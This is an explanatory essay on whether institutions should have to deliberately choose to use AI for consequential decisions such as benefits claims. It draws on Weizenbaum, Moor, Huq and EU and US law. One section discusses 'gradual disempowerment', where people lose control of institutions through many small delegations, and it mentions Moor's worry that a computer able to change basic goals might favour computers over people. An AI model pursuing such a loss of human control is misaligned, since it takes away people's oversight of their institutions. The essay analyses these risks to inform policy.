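# Should people have to choose to use AI for consequential decisions?

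## What it means to require a choice to use AI

A *choice requirement* is a rule that allows an institution to use an automated decision system for a consequential decision only after an identifiable person or body has deliberately chosen to use it. A *consequential decision* is one that substantially affects someone's life, rights, income, health or safety, such as a decision about a diagnosis, a job application or a benefits claim. An *automated decision system* is software that makes such a decision, or that produces a score or recommendation that a person uses to make it.

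In a hypothetical benefits agency, staff decide 10,000 disability claims a month and get 8% of them wrong, or 800 claims. They deny money to some people who qualify and pay some who don't. A supplier offers a system that would get 5% wrong, or 500 claims. The system may fail on some claims that staff would have got right, so switching could change who is affected by errors as well as how many errors there are. Both rates also assume that the staff or the system work alone. A caseworker who sees the system's answer before deciding could have an error rate higher than both rates, lower than both, or between them.

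The agency, which puts the system into use, is the *deploying institution*. The caseworker, who handles the individual case, is the *operator*, and the claimant is the *affected person*.

### A rule on people and a property of the system

People who want AI used only by deliberate choice tend to want both a rule for people and software designed to discourage use. The rule is that someone with the authority to do so must have decided to use the system for a claim before the claim goes through it. The software is designed either to make deciding without AI the default or to keep the system from handling some cases.

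The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that came out of a 2017 conference, include a well-known short version of the rule on people, which is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers about this principle. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, pointed out that people build AI systems, so in some sense people have delegated every decision those systems make, and it is unclear what would break the principle. He therefore emphasized conscious choice, saying that whatever the machines decide, "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". On that reading, the benefits agency breaks the rule if the system is deciding claims and nobody at the agency ever decided that it should, even though the engineers made many other choices when they wrote the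 software.

Greene also gave the example of a walking robot. The person controlling it does not choose where each foot lands, because they agreed beforehand to leave that to the robot. Similarly, a choice to use AI can cover a whole class of decisions, so the agency does not have to make that choice 10,000 times a month.

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) describes systems that withdraw or limit their help under conditions an organisation has built into the software, and calls this property "algorithmic resignation". The conditions may depend on the case, for instance when a claim looks unlike anything in the system's training data, or on the user, since a junior doctor may gain from a prompt that a senior one doesn't need. In the strictest form, staff cannot see the output at all, while in milder forms they see it with a disclaimer, a reminder of office policy or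 a warning that the system is uncertain.

Two terms cover most of this. *Abstention* is a system's declining to decide a case and passing it to a human. *Friction* is a deliberate step, delay or effort placed between a person and the use of AI. If the benefits system returns no score for a claimant with a very rare illness, that is abstention. If a caseworker must type a reason before the score appears, that is friction. (The same machinery can push the other way. Bhatt and Sargeant would also let an organisation make its staff look at a recommendation before they can proceed, so built-in controls on use do not always lean against it.)

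The agency could meet either half of the requirement without the other. Suppose its director signs an order adopting the system for all disability claims, and the software starts scoring every claim the next morning. Somebody chose to use it, but the software has no default against being used. Now suppose instead that the system arrives in an upgrade to the case-management software, decides the ordinary claims and returns unusual ones to staff. It leaves some claims to people, but nobody at the agency chose to let it decide the rest.

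### Choosing before, reviewing after

Choosing to use AI on a claim means deciding whether it should have a part in the decision, before it has produced any output. Review comes later, when a person checks whether the output is right. People often conflate the two when they discuss "human oversight".

*Human Agency and Oversight* sets out a European Union expert group's separate terms for reviewing an AI system's decisions and choosing whether to use the system. "Human-in-the-loop", the term for reviewing, refers to the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle of the system. "Human-in-command", which covers choosing, is broader. It includes the ability to decide when and how to use the system in a particular situation, including the decision not to use it.

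Choosing to use AI is different from reviewing its output. The director of a disability claims office might study a system for three months, adopt it by signed order, and let it send decision letters to claimants without anyone reviewing them. Or a software update might place a recommended answer at the top of every file. Conscientious caseworkers might then check each recommendation against the medical evidence and correct any errors, even though nobody decided that AI should make recommendations on disability claims.

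Reviewers can also *rubber-stamp* outputs, which means approving them without examining them. If an agency's caseworkers click "approve" on 10,000 recommendations a month as they come up, the agency will have a signature on record for each one even though nobody reviewed them.

### Who could do the choosing

There are three candidates, and "a human must choose" does not pick between them.

The deploying institution can choose once for everything. A single order from the director covers 120,000 claims a year.

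The operator can choose whether to use AI for each claim. This is the oldest sense of the idea in research on automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" of automation in general as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by human operators. To have this choice, the operator needs a real alternative and must know that it is available. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats the choice as one between the automation and a manual or less advanced method, and lists failure to recognise that both are available as one cause of bad choices. If the score is already on the screen when the caseworker opens the file, she sees it before she has a chance to choose whether to use it.

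The affected person can also make the choice, but only for her own case. The Biden White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* would let members of the public opt out of an automated system and use a human alternative. It would also provide a human fallback when the system fails or causes harm. People opt out beforehand but use the fallback after something has gone wrong, so a claimant could have one without the other.

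These choices usually depend on earlier ones made by others. A caseworker can decline to use the system on a given claim only if the agency has left her that option, and a claimant can refuse it only if someone has made sure a person can decide the claim instead. But a caseworker can also choose to use AI when the agency has not, for example by pasting a claimant's medical history into a public chatbot.

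### How AI gets in when nobody chooses

A supplier can add AI to a product that is used to make consequential decisions. The supplier is not one of the three choosers, so AI can become part of those decisions without any of the three having chosen it.

An institution can start using AI without choosing to when a vendor adds it to software the institution already uses. In 2023 Turnitin, whose software universities use to check student work for plagiarism, switched on a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), customers had less than 24 hours' notice, no option at the time to disable the feature and no insight into how it worked. Vanderbilt decided to turn the detector off after several months of using and testing it.

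Governments buy software on similar terms. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for use by US federal agencies, used to make suppliers ask permission before significantly changing their service. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that suppliers may send a notice instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires a supplier adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way to give notice at least 30 business days before starting. A supplier adding another model to an already approved AI service, without exposing the data to new services, must give notice no later than 10 business days after finishing. These are security rules, and an agency may still be free not to use a new feature. But a notice only gives the agency an opportunity to choose, and the change goes ahead if nobody reads it.

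AI can also come as part of a larger software purchase. When a benefits agency renews its case-management software, for example, the people who sign the contract might compare price and reliability and get a module that recommends eligibility decisions along with the rest. Some purchases get very little scrutiny. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), which draws on interviews with employees of seven cities, describes six common steps in public purchasing and notes that AI bought on a purchasing card, or through a contract that several governments share, skips several of them. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) reports a panel at which one speaker advised governments to assume that every cloud service now contains AI, though this was a rule of thumb and not based on a count. The officials there agreed that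 asking for an off switch is worthwhile, and that some products have only a single switch while others let an administrator enable AI for one agency and not another.

AI can also come into use because somebody leaves a setting on. Zendesk (2025), which sells customer-service software, announced in February that new buyers of its advanced AI add-on would find several features already active, including automatic detection of the intent, language and sentiment of incoming messages. This is a milder case than Turnitin's because those buyers had chosen to buy AI, but they had not necessarily chosen to have software sort their messages by sentiment. In a benefits office, a feature like that could affect whose claim gets read first.

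An institution can also come to automate decisions more slowly, without new software, when a tool it adopted as an aid ends up making the decisions. The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many of them were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and ICO's *Key findings* adds that many did not consider that automated decision-making was taking place. The employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common this is across the economy. At the benefits agency, the director might approve a score to help staff sort the queue. Pressed for time, staff then read only the claims that score above a certain line and refuse the others unread. Those refusals are automated decisions,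 even though the director approved the score only for sorting.

### Defaults, opt-in and opt-out

A *default* is what happens if nobody acts. Under *opt-in*, AI stays off until somebody turns it on, while under *opt-out* it stays on until somebody turns it off. A *default against use* applies opt-in to decisions, so the office decides the claim without AI unless someone brings it in.

It matters who can turn the AI on or off. The benefits system might be opt-in for the agency, because an administrator has to enable it, but opt-out for caseworkers, who find it already running and can turn it off. Claimants might have no control over it. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) lists questions for government buyers to ask suppliers. It was published by GovRAMP, which does for state and local governments roughly what FedRAMP does for federal agencies. It says leading practice is for AI features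 to be opt-in after administrators have had training. Its other questions include whether administrators can enable AI for only some users, and whether they can disable it without losing the product's core functions.

Requiring a choice differs from setting a default against use, although the two fit together well. The agency could meet the requirement without any default by using a form that will not advance until the caseworker picks "with the system" or "without". An opt-out setting is harder to classify, because the software behaves the same whether an administrator chose to leave the setting on after studying it or made no choice because they never opened the menu.

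### Relying too much and too little

People can rely on AI too much or too little, whether or not they chose to use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *overreliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *underreliance* as rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley earlier called these "misuse" and "disuse". *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Overreliance is one of its results, but a caseworker with this habit who happens to approve a correct recommendation has made no error on that claim.

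The office could make fewer mistakes even if its caseworkers overrelied on the system. Suppose they accept every recommendation. They overrely on the system in the 500 claims it gets wrong and underrely on it in none, yet the office makes 300 fewer errors a month than it did before it had the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* makes the same point in general terms. People who always follow an accurate system may perform better, but their reliance is still not appropriate because they are complying with the system without telling good advice from bad.

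People who deliberately choose to use AI can still rely on it too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that overreliance typically arises without any intent to offload responsibility. Even if the director chose the system with great care and each caseworker opened it on purpose, the caseworkers may still approve all 500 of its mistakes.

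## Deciding whether a choice should be required at all

Requiring a choice can delay the use of a better system, even when people choose well. If the benefits agency's director takes six months to decide on the system, and the supplier's 5% figure is right, staff will make about 1,800 more wrong decisions in that time than the system would have made. People who support the requirement need a reason that justifies the delay.

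The reasons people give for requiring a choice would justify quite different rules. Some, if sound, justify banning AI from certain decisions, however carefully the director chooses. Others justify only a requirement to test the system properly before it handles real claims.

### Right answers on the wrong basis

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program in the 1960s called ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning what people typed into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes Weizenbaum's surprise at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not let computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions. He accepted that computers can make these decisions and may get some of them right, but objected that they would decide "always and necessarily on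 bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs, because it would learn about the world differently from a person who grew up among people. The argument's other premise is that judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient is one of those affairs, because it takes wisdom.

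John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, had reviewed the book. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what harm the cure does. He feared that patients whose therapist is a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects. Researchers could in principle look for this effect, but Weizenbaum offered it as a belief and had no measurements.

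In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) objected that Weizenbaum confused lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider may know too little about a community to make decisions for it, but a well-informed outsider can make good ones, as a visiting doctor might. Moor also found it unclear whether "bases" meant the computer's internal workings or the reasons it could give. Either way, Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject those bases. A computer could conceivably support a ruling with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

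Moor seems right that "always and necessarily" claims more than the argument supports. The same passage in Weizenbaum's book ends with the weaker claim that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. A ban on those grounds could end one day, although it is hard to say what would show that a computer had become wise.

A permanent ban needs an argument that even a correct decision, with good reasons given, would be unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises one from a 1999 paper by Thompson. Thompson would not let a computer judge people unless it could recognise that it shares in their humanity, because otherwise it would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions. This is a moral premise, so evidence of accuracy cannot refute it. If it applies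 to disability claims, the agency must not use the system to decide them, even after three months of study and a signed order.

### Moor's alternative: find out how good the computer is

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that we need evidence to judge how well a computer makes a given kind of decision. That evidence can come from the computer's record and from the justifications it offers. Where standards are clear, the record is usually enough, as with a bettor who keeps picking winning horses. Where standards are fuzzy, as when a professor gives grades, people may not agree on which decisions are right, so the justifications matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, and they sometimes disagreed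 among themselves about the right therapy.

Whether a disability claimant earned less than the legal limit has a clear answer, but whether her pain leaves her able to work may not. The figures of 8% and 5% are based on the assumption that every claim has a clear answer.

Even if computers become competent, people might want to reserve some decisions for humans. Moor considered three rules for doing this, which he called "dubious maxims", and gave a counterexample to each.

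Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make certain medical decisions, even if people wanted to make them, if it made them far better than people and so saved many lives. He still saw the appeal of the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, since nobody would want a computer choosing which shoe to put on first in the morning.

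Another view is that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Moor objected that some work is very boring or dangerous, such as some factory work or prolonged space travel, and that it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions than to make people endure it.

The last is that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor imagined that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the accident rate rose sharply whenever people took over. In that case, he thought it would be better to stop people from taking over.

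These counterexamples count against rules without exceptions, but less strongly against a choice requirement, which allows AI in all three cases once someone has looked at the consequences and decided that they favour using it. Moor wanted people to make that comparison in each kind of situation, treating computer decision making as an instrument and asking whether it serves our goals better than the alternative.

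Moor would prohibit computers from making only one kind of decision: what our basic goals and values should be, and which should take priority. We judge every other decision by these goals, and we have nothing further by which to judge the goals themselves. A computer that could change them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought this prohibition would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

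He also said people have a duty that continues after they adopt a computer. Whenever it makes decisions, they must ask what its competence is, how anyone has demonstrated it, and why, given our goals and values, using the computer here is better than using a person. His example was a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Someone who asked what the computer was competent to do would learn that somebody else had decided to lay them off.

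So Moor's position includes much of a choice requirement, though he didn't call it that. It also requires more than approving the system when it is bought. An agency that tested its system once and never checked it again would be neglecting the duty, particularly if the claims had changed since.

### Values inside ordinary decisions

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replied that Moor's one prohibition, on computers choosing values, cannot work because values are intertwined with computer decision making.

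The benefits agency shows why this is plausible. Suppose its system has two settings. One produces 400 wrongful refusals and 100 wrongful payments a month, or 500 errors in all. The other produces 150 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful payments, or 550 errors. A supplier who wants the lowest error rate will choose the first setting, and so treat refusing money to someone who needs it as no worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. Many people would disagree with that judgment, but they may never learn that the supplier made it.

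A defender of Moor can answer that people should set the trade-off and let the computer apply it. The director might say that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, in which case the second setting is clearly better. This works when people can state the trade-off as a number.

It works less well in criminal sentencing, an example from Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). An algorithm can try to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that prediction should weigh against, say, what the defendant deserves. They warn that judges who see a score may give reoffending more weight simply because that is what the score predicts. The tool would then have changed the judges' priorities, even though they used it only for a prediction.

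If Johnson is right, applying Moor's prohibition strictly would stop computers from making nearly any consequential decision, which is far from what Moor wanted. The more moderate conclusion is that whoever chooses the system must also choose its trade-offs. A director who approves the 5% error rate without asking which errors it includes has left part of the decision to the supplier.

### Someone has to answer for it

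*The Limits of Computation* quotes another worry of Weizenbaum's, from 1972. He wrote that once a machine decides, no human is responsible for "what the machine says", and people lose any basis for challenging it.

This leads to a separate argument for requiring a choice, which runs as follows:

- Somebody should be able to answer for a consequential decision, which means explaining it and taking the blame if it was careless.
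- A computer cannot answer for anything. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* compares resenting a person who punches you, which can be appropriate, with resenting a cat that bites you, which isn't. It argues that computers are not the kind of thing one can appropriately resent.
- The people around the computer can all point to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the "problem of many hands". The programmer who made a mistake is typically not the user whose action caused the harm, and both worked in groups.
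- So unless an identifiable person or body chose to hand over the decision, it may be impossible to find anyone who answers for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked in 1999 how much of a role accountable people could responsibly give a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. He distinguished six senses of responsibility, including causing an outcome, performing a role, being morally accountable and overseeing how others perform a role. He concluded that people should not give up oversight altogether, because computers can go grossly wrong.

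That doesn't mean checking every case. Kuflik distinguished overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews, and used our experience with experts such as doctors as a guide to balancing the two. A patient can take what a doctor prescribes without checking each prescription, and still look for another doctor if the treatment isn't working. Similarly, the director could let the system decide individual claims as long as she keeps reviewing whether it should continue to.

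One could object that the law can hold someone responsible without requiring anyone to choose. A statute could make the agency liable for every wrongful refusal, whether staff, software or a random draw produced it. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for software with a great impact on society and individuals. If the agency has to pay either way, a signed order might seem to add little.

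One reply draws on Nissenbaum's own distinction between accountability and liability to compensate. Compensation gives a claimant her money, perhaps two years late, but it may not lead anyone to improve the system. It also doesn't tell her why anyone thought the system was fit to judge her claim. She can get that explanation only if someone considered whether to use the system. Liability could still encourage careful choices, so it can work alongside a rule that requires someone to choose.

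Putting someone's name on a form is also not enough to make them responsible. According to the encyclopedia, Cass holds that people are responsible for what they cause knowingly and voluntarily. A director who signs without knowing how the system fails does not act knowingly, and a caseworker whose manager orders her to follow its advice does not act voluntarily. An agency that blamed either of them would comply with the requirement on paper but defeat its purpose.

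### What a machine leaves out

Solove and Matsumi object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should make decisions because humans make them badly. They think the two kinds of decision are too different to compare this way. Machines work from what someone has turned into data, but many facts that matter about a person are hard to measure. Giving a decision to a machine therefore also changes what the decision is about.

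A disability form might record that a claimant can lift ten kilograms, but not that doing so leaves her in bed the next day. A caseworker who talks to her could find this out. Solove and Matsumi also argue that emotion helps people notice what is valuable, and that algorithms do not feel emotion.

One objection to Solove and Matsumi's argument is that the caseworker may never talk to the claimant. Staff who handle 10,000 claims a month probably decide most of them from the same forms the AI system would read, and Solove and Matsumi concede that people often use numbers as shortcuts. Part of their argument also applies better to older scoring tools than to language models, which can read a claimant's letter or a doctor's notes. A fair comparison would compare what the system reads with what caseworkers read in practice.

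Their point about decisions with no correct answer survives this objection. There can be a fact about whether someone committed a crime, but the right sentence depends on what punishment is for, and giving a machine more information does not settle that. Their position here is close to Weizenbaum's, although they say only that algorithms are not yet ready for such decisions and might never be.

They also worry about scale, because a biased official harms the people whose cases she handles, while a biased system can harm everyone in the same way. They even see some value in human inconsistency, since inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. This is harder to accept, because two claimants with the same illness can fairly complain if one gets money and the other doesn't just because their files went to different desks. Consistent errors are also easier to correct all at once, provided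 someone finds them, so a good deal depends on whether the agency tests and monitors the system for errors.

Solove and Matsumi's evidence on combining people and machines matters more for a choice requirement. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires judges to receive warnings about the limits of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They report an experiment in which the same warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions. If people cannot reliably discount a score once they have seen it, it becomes more important to decide whether to show it to them at all.

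### Many small delegations

The arguments so far concern individual decisions delegated to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, addresses their combined effect. It argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system seizes it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that dependence shrinks as AI takes over more of what people do.

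At the benefits agency, this might begin with the system deciding the simplest fifth of claims. It makes fewer errors, so the agency gives it another fifth each year. Each step is sensible given the one before. After five years, the experienced assessors have left, nobody can tell when the system is wrong about a hard claim, and the agency can no longer go back to deciding claims itself.

Competition makes it harder to stop partway through a shift to AI. A private disability insurer that keeps its human assessors may have to charge more than a rival that has replaced them with AI, and it will lose customers even if both insurers would have preferred to keep human assessors. Moor warned in 1979 that economic incentives could keep people from asking whether a computer is competent and why they should use it.

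A choice requirement would not prevent any of this by itself, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the argument to support one. The director in the example chose deliberately every time, and with good evidence. The requirement would, however, leave a record of each delegation, so that a legislature or an auditor could add them up. Preventing the outcome would take a further measure, such as limiting the share of claims the system decides or making the agency keep enough assessors to run without it.

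Another objection is that people can control work they do not perform. Ministers answer for benefits agencies without deciding any claims, and a system that accurately reported its own decisions could make an agency easier to control than it is now. This seems right, but a minister who distrusts her officials can appoint others, while an agency with no assessors left may be able to choose only between AI suppliers. The concern that many reversible steps could add up to an irreversible one depends on a forecast about institutions, and reasonable people can give that forecast very different weights.

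### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers whether someone facing a state benefit or a coercive measure has a right to have a human decide. He examines four possible grounds for such a right:

- machine decisions may be less accurate across the population;
- the individual has an interest in taking part and in offering reasons;
- the state ought to act on reasons and to treat people as individuals;
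- machine decisions may have bad effects on the wider system.

He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He thinks the limits should depend on what predictive tools can technically do. They suit decisions that an institution makes often and has enough past data about. That covers welfare, hiring and the predictions that courts use in bail and sentencing, but excludes much of what courts now settle at trial. For the decisions it covers, he would usually give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

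When a machine makes mistakes, an institution can improve it or replace it with a person, but replacing it makes sense only if the person would do better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sets out Huq's view that there is no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to remedy. A right to a human decision might also give institutions less reason to build better systems.

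Letting people appeal to a human does not necessarily help either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which most objections to machine-assigned grades come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low marks. Human reviewers raise some of those marks by mistake, so the total number of errors goes up.

Huq acknowledges the appeal of human judgement. He retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. The case is troubling, but it doesn't show how many people lose housing because a tired official confuses two files, and a better background check might have prevented the error.

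Huq's argument is weaker where it makes an exception for ethical decisions. Solove and Matsumi quote him as saying that machine decisions are not currently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components. The exception is small if there are few such decisions. But if Johnson is right that ordinary computer decisions are full of values, it might cover many of the welfare and sentencing decisions that Huq thinks machines can handle. Much of the disagreement between Huq and his critics is about whether people can settle the values in advance and leave the machine with only a prediction to make.

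Huq also argues against something slightly different from a choice requirement. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of this right: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, opting out in favour of a human decision-maker, and excluding machines from certain kinds of decision altogether. An agency could meet a choice requirement without offering any of these. If its director tests an AI system, checks that it is well calibrated and adopts it for every claim, she has made a deliberate choice, and Huq has little to object to.

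### Not using AI also has victims

A more direct objection to withholding AI is that it leaves some people worse off. In the hypothetical agency, 300 more people a month get a wrong decision when staff decide than when the system does. These people are easy to overlook because the agency did nothing new to them.

Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to having people decide, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. A choice requirement would not have helped, because people in Flint did choose, and the harm fell on the residents whose bad pipes stayed in the ground.

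Is there a moral difference between the errors an agency already makes and the errors it would introduce? Suppose 350 of the 800 claims that staff get wrong are also among the 500 that the system gets wrong. Switching to the system would then correct 450 errors and introduce 150 new ones. The 150 claimants whose claims staff would have got right can say that the agency made them worse off by changing how it decides.

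The 150 have a real complaint, but the 450 have a similar one if the agency stays as it is, because it knew of a method that would have decided their claims correctly and didn't use it. For the two groups to count equally, each of the 150 would have to count three times as much as each of the 450, and it is hard to see why they should. The agency might have a better reason to hesitate if the 150 all had the same rare illness, because it would then be moving its errors onto one group.

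This objection is strongest against a ban, under which the extra 300 errors a month continue indefinitely. It also applies to a default against use, under which the errors continue until someone acts. If the law instead required the director to decide by a set date and give reasons for either answer, the requirement would cause extra errors only while the decision was pending. All of this assumes that the 5% was measured on claims like the agency's own, not taken from a sales presentation.

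### Is a default against use just status quo bias?

*Status quo bias* is a preference for the existing state of affairs because it exists. Someone who thinks people should have to deliberately choose to have AI make a decision, but not to have a human make it, may simply be used to human decisions.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for status quo bias. Under this test, people who oppose a change in one direction say whether they would favour a change in the other and, if not, explain why things happen to be best as they are. A natural way to apply it to AI is to imagine that AI already makes the decisions. Suppose a system has decided every disability claim for twenty years and gets 5% wrong. Would we replace it with caseworkers who are expected to get 8% wrong?

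If only errors matter, few people would accept 300 more wrong decisions a month so that humans could make them. So anyone who objects to the system because it makes mistakes, but still wants the agency to keep using staff, probably has some status quo bias or doubts the numbers.

Doubting the numbers is reasonable, but it doesn't always favour humans. In the actual agency, the staff have a record and the system has only a supplier's estimate. In the reversed one, the system has a twenty-year record and the caseworkers are untested, so caution about untested methods would favour keeping the system. Such caution supports a default against whatever is new, which at the moment usually means AI.

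Some of the other arguments still apply after the reversal. Weizenbaum would presumably want psychiatric decisions returned to humans however well the computer had performed, since his argument never depended on computers making errors. Solove and Matsumi could say the same about sentencing. Such positions may be wrong, but they are not status quo bias, because they would favour the same side whether humans or AI already made the decisions.

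In the reversed world, the argument from responsibility would require someone to take responsibility for the system. A director could do that by reviewing the system and keeping it, so the agency would not have to hire caseworkers. If it did hire them, someone would have to answer for handing decisions to them. We already expect this when people make decisions, since agencies appoint officials and give them authority to decide. To that extent, a choice requirement holds AI to no stricter standard than we apply to people.

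The default also gets some support from the fact that moving from staff to AI may be harder to undo than moving from AI to staff. An agency that moves to AI may lose its assessors and need years to train more, whereas one that moves back to staff can probably keep the software or buy it again. It makes sense to think longer before taking the step that is harder to undo. But this argument applies only where the agency would lose its assessors. It is weaker if the agency keeps some assessors doing the work, and it is a poor reason to hold back a system that checks claims alongside a full staff.

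### Which rule each argument supports

The argument from responsibility most directly supports requiring a choice, because the problem it identifies is that no one decided to delegate. Moor's continuing duty supports requiring people to renew that choice, and Johnson's reply extends this to the trade-offs inside the system. The fear of gradually losing control supports recording the choices, but it is also a reason for limits that no individual choice would set.

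Weizenbaum's and Thompson's arguments support a ban. Solove and Matsumi's point about value judgements also supports one for decisions such as the length of a criminal sentence, if no one can settle the values beforehand. People who accept these arguments should not be content with a choice requirement, since an agency could still choose to use AI for decisions where they think it should not be used.

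Moor's point that competence should be judged on evidence, Huq's proposal, and the complaint of people harmed by human errors all support better testing. None of them gives a reason to favour human decisions simply because humans make them. If these were the only good arguments, the agency should test its staff and the AI system on the same claims and use whichever does better, with no special rule for AI.

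A default against using AI needs more justification than any of this. The best reasons for such a default are that the system is untested or that adopting it would be hard to reverse. An agency can remove the first reason by running a trial, and much of the second by keeping some of its human assessors.

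## Deciding which decisions the requirement covers

A choice requirement has to specify which subjects it covers (such as benefits and hiring), how much the AI must contribute to a decision before the rule applies, and which decisions nobody may choose AI for. Few existing laws explicitly require a choice. Most impose other duties when decisions are automated, such as telling the affected person or having a human check the result. But their drafters had to draw the same boundaries, so anyone writing a new rule can borrow their wording and learn from where it fails.

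### The list of subjects

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance), law enforcement, migration and the courts. The entries are fairly specific. The employment entry, for example, includes systems that filter job applications. Suppliers and users of these systems have duties such as risk management and human oversight.

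Most of those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, which National Law Review notes include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

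California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover "significant decisions". PYMNTS quotes the definition, which includes decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work and pay, or healthcare. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from the same date, has a longer list. Its "consequential decisions" can concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

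The European list, Annex III, includes scores that help judges choose a sentence, but neither American list does. Both American lists include housing, while Annex III has no separate entry for private landlords who screen tenants.

Which decisions a law covers depends on its exemptions as well as its list. Colorado's list includes health care, but the act exempts most decisions by hospitals and health plans that fall under the federal health-privacy law. It also treats insurers subject to an existing Colorado insurance law as already complying. The hypothetical benefits agency's decisions would be on the European list. They would fall outside California's rules because, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the underlying law generally does not apply to government agencies. Colorado's list includes public benefits, but the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado",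 and the definition doesn't settle whether a state agency is one.

Colorado also leaves out routine scheduling, administrative routing and similar work, so long as the work does not materially influence who gets a service. That condition matters because a system that only sorts the agency's queue looks like routing, but a claimant it keeps putting last may go four months without money.

A drafter could cover any decision with a serious enough effect instead of listing specific decisions. This would catch uses that nobody foresaw. But the agency would then have to judge whether an effect is serious enough, and an agency that dislikes the rule will tend to find that it isn't. A list with a general clause at the end seems better than either alone, since it settles the common cases and can still cover the rest.

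### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a general clause that gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

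Under guidelines that EU data-protection regulators endorsed in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a human took part. To take a decision outside the rule, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If any involvement were enough, an organisation could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve".

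When one company produces a score and another acts on it, each can try to avoid the requirement by claiming that it made no automated decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it declined to give the details and argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

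The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

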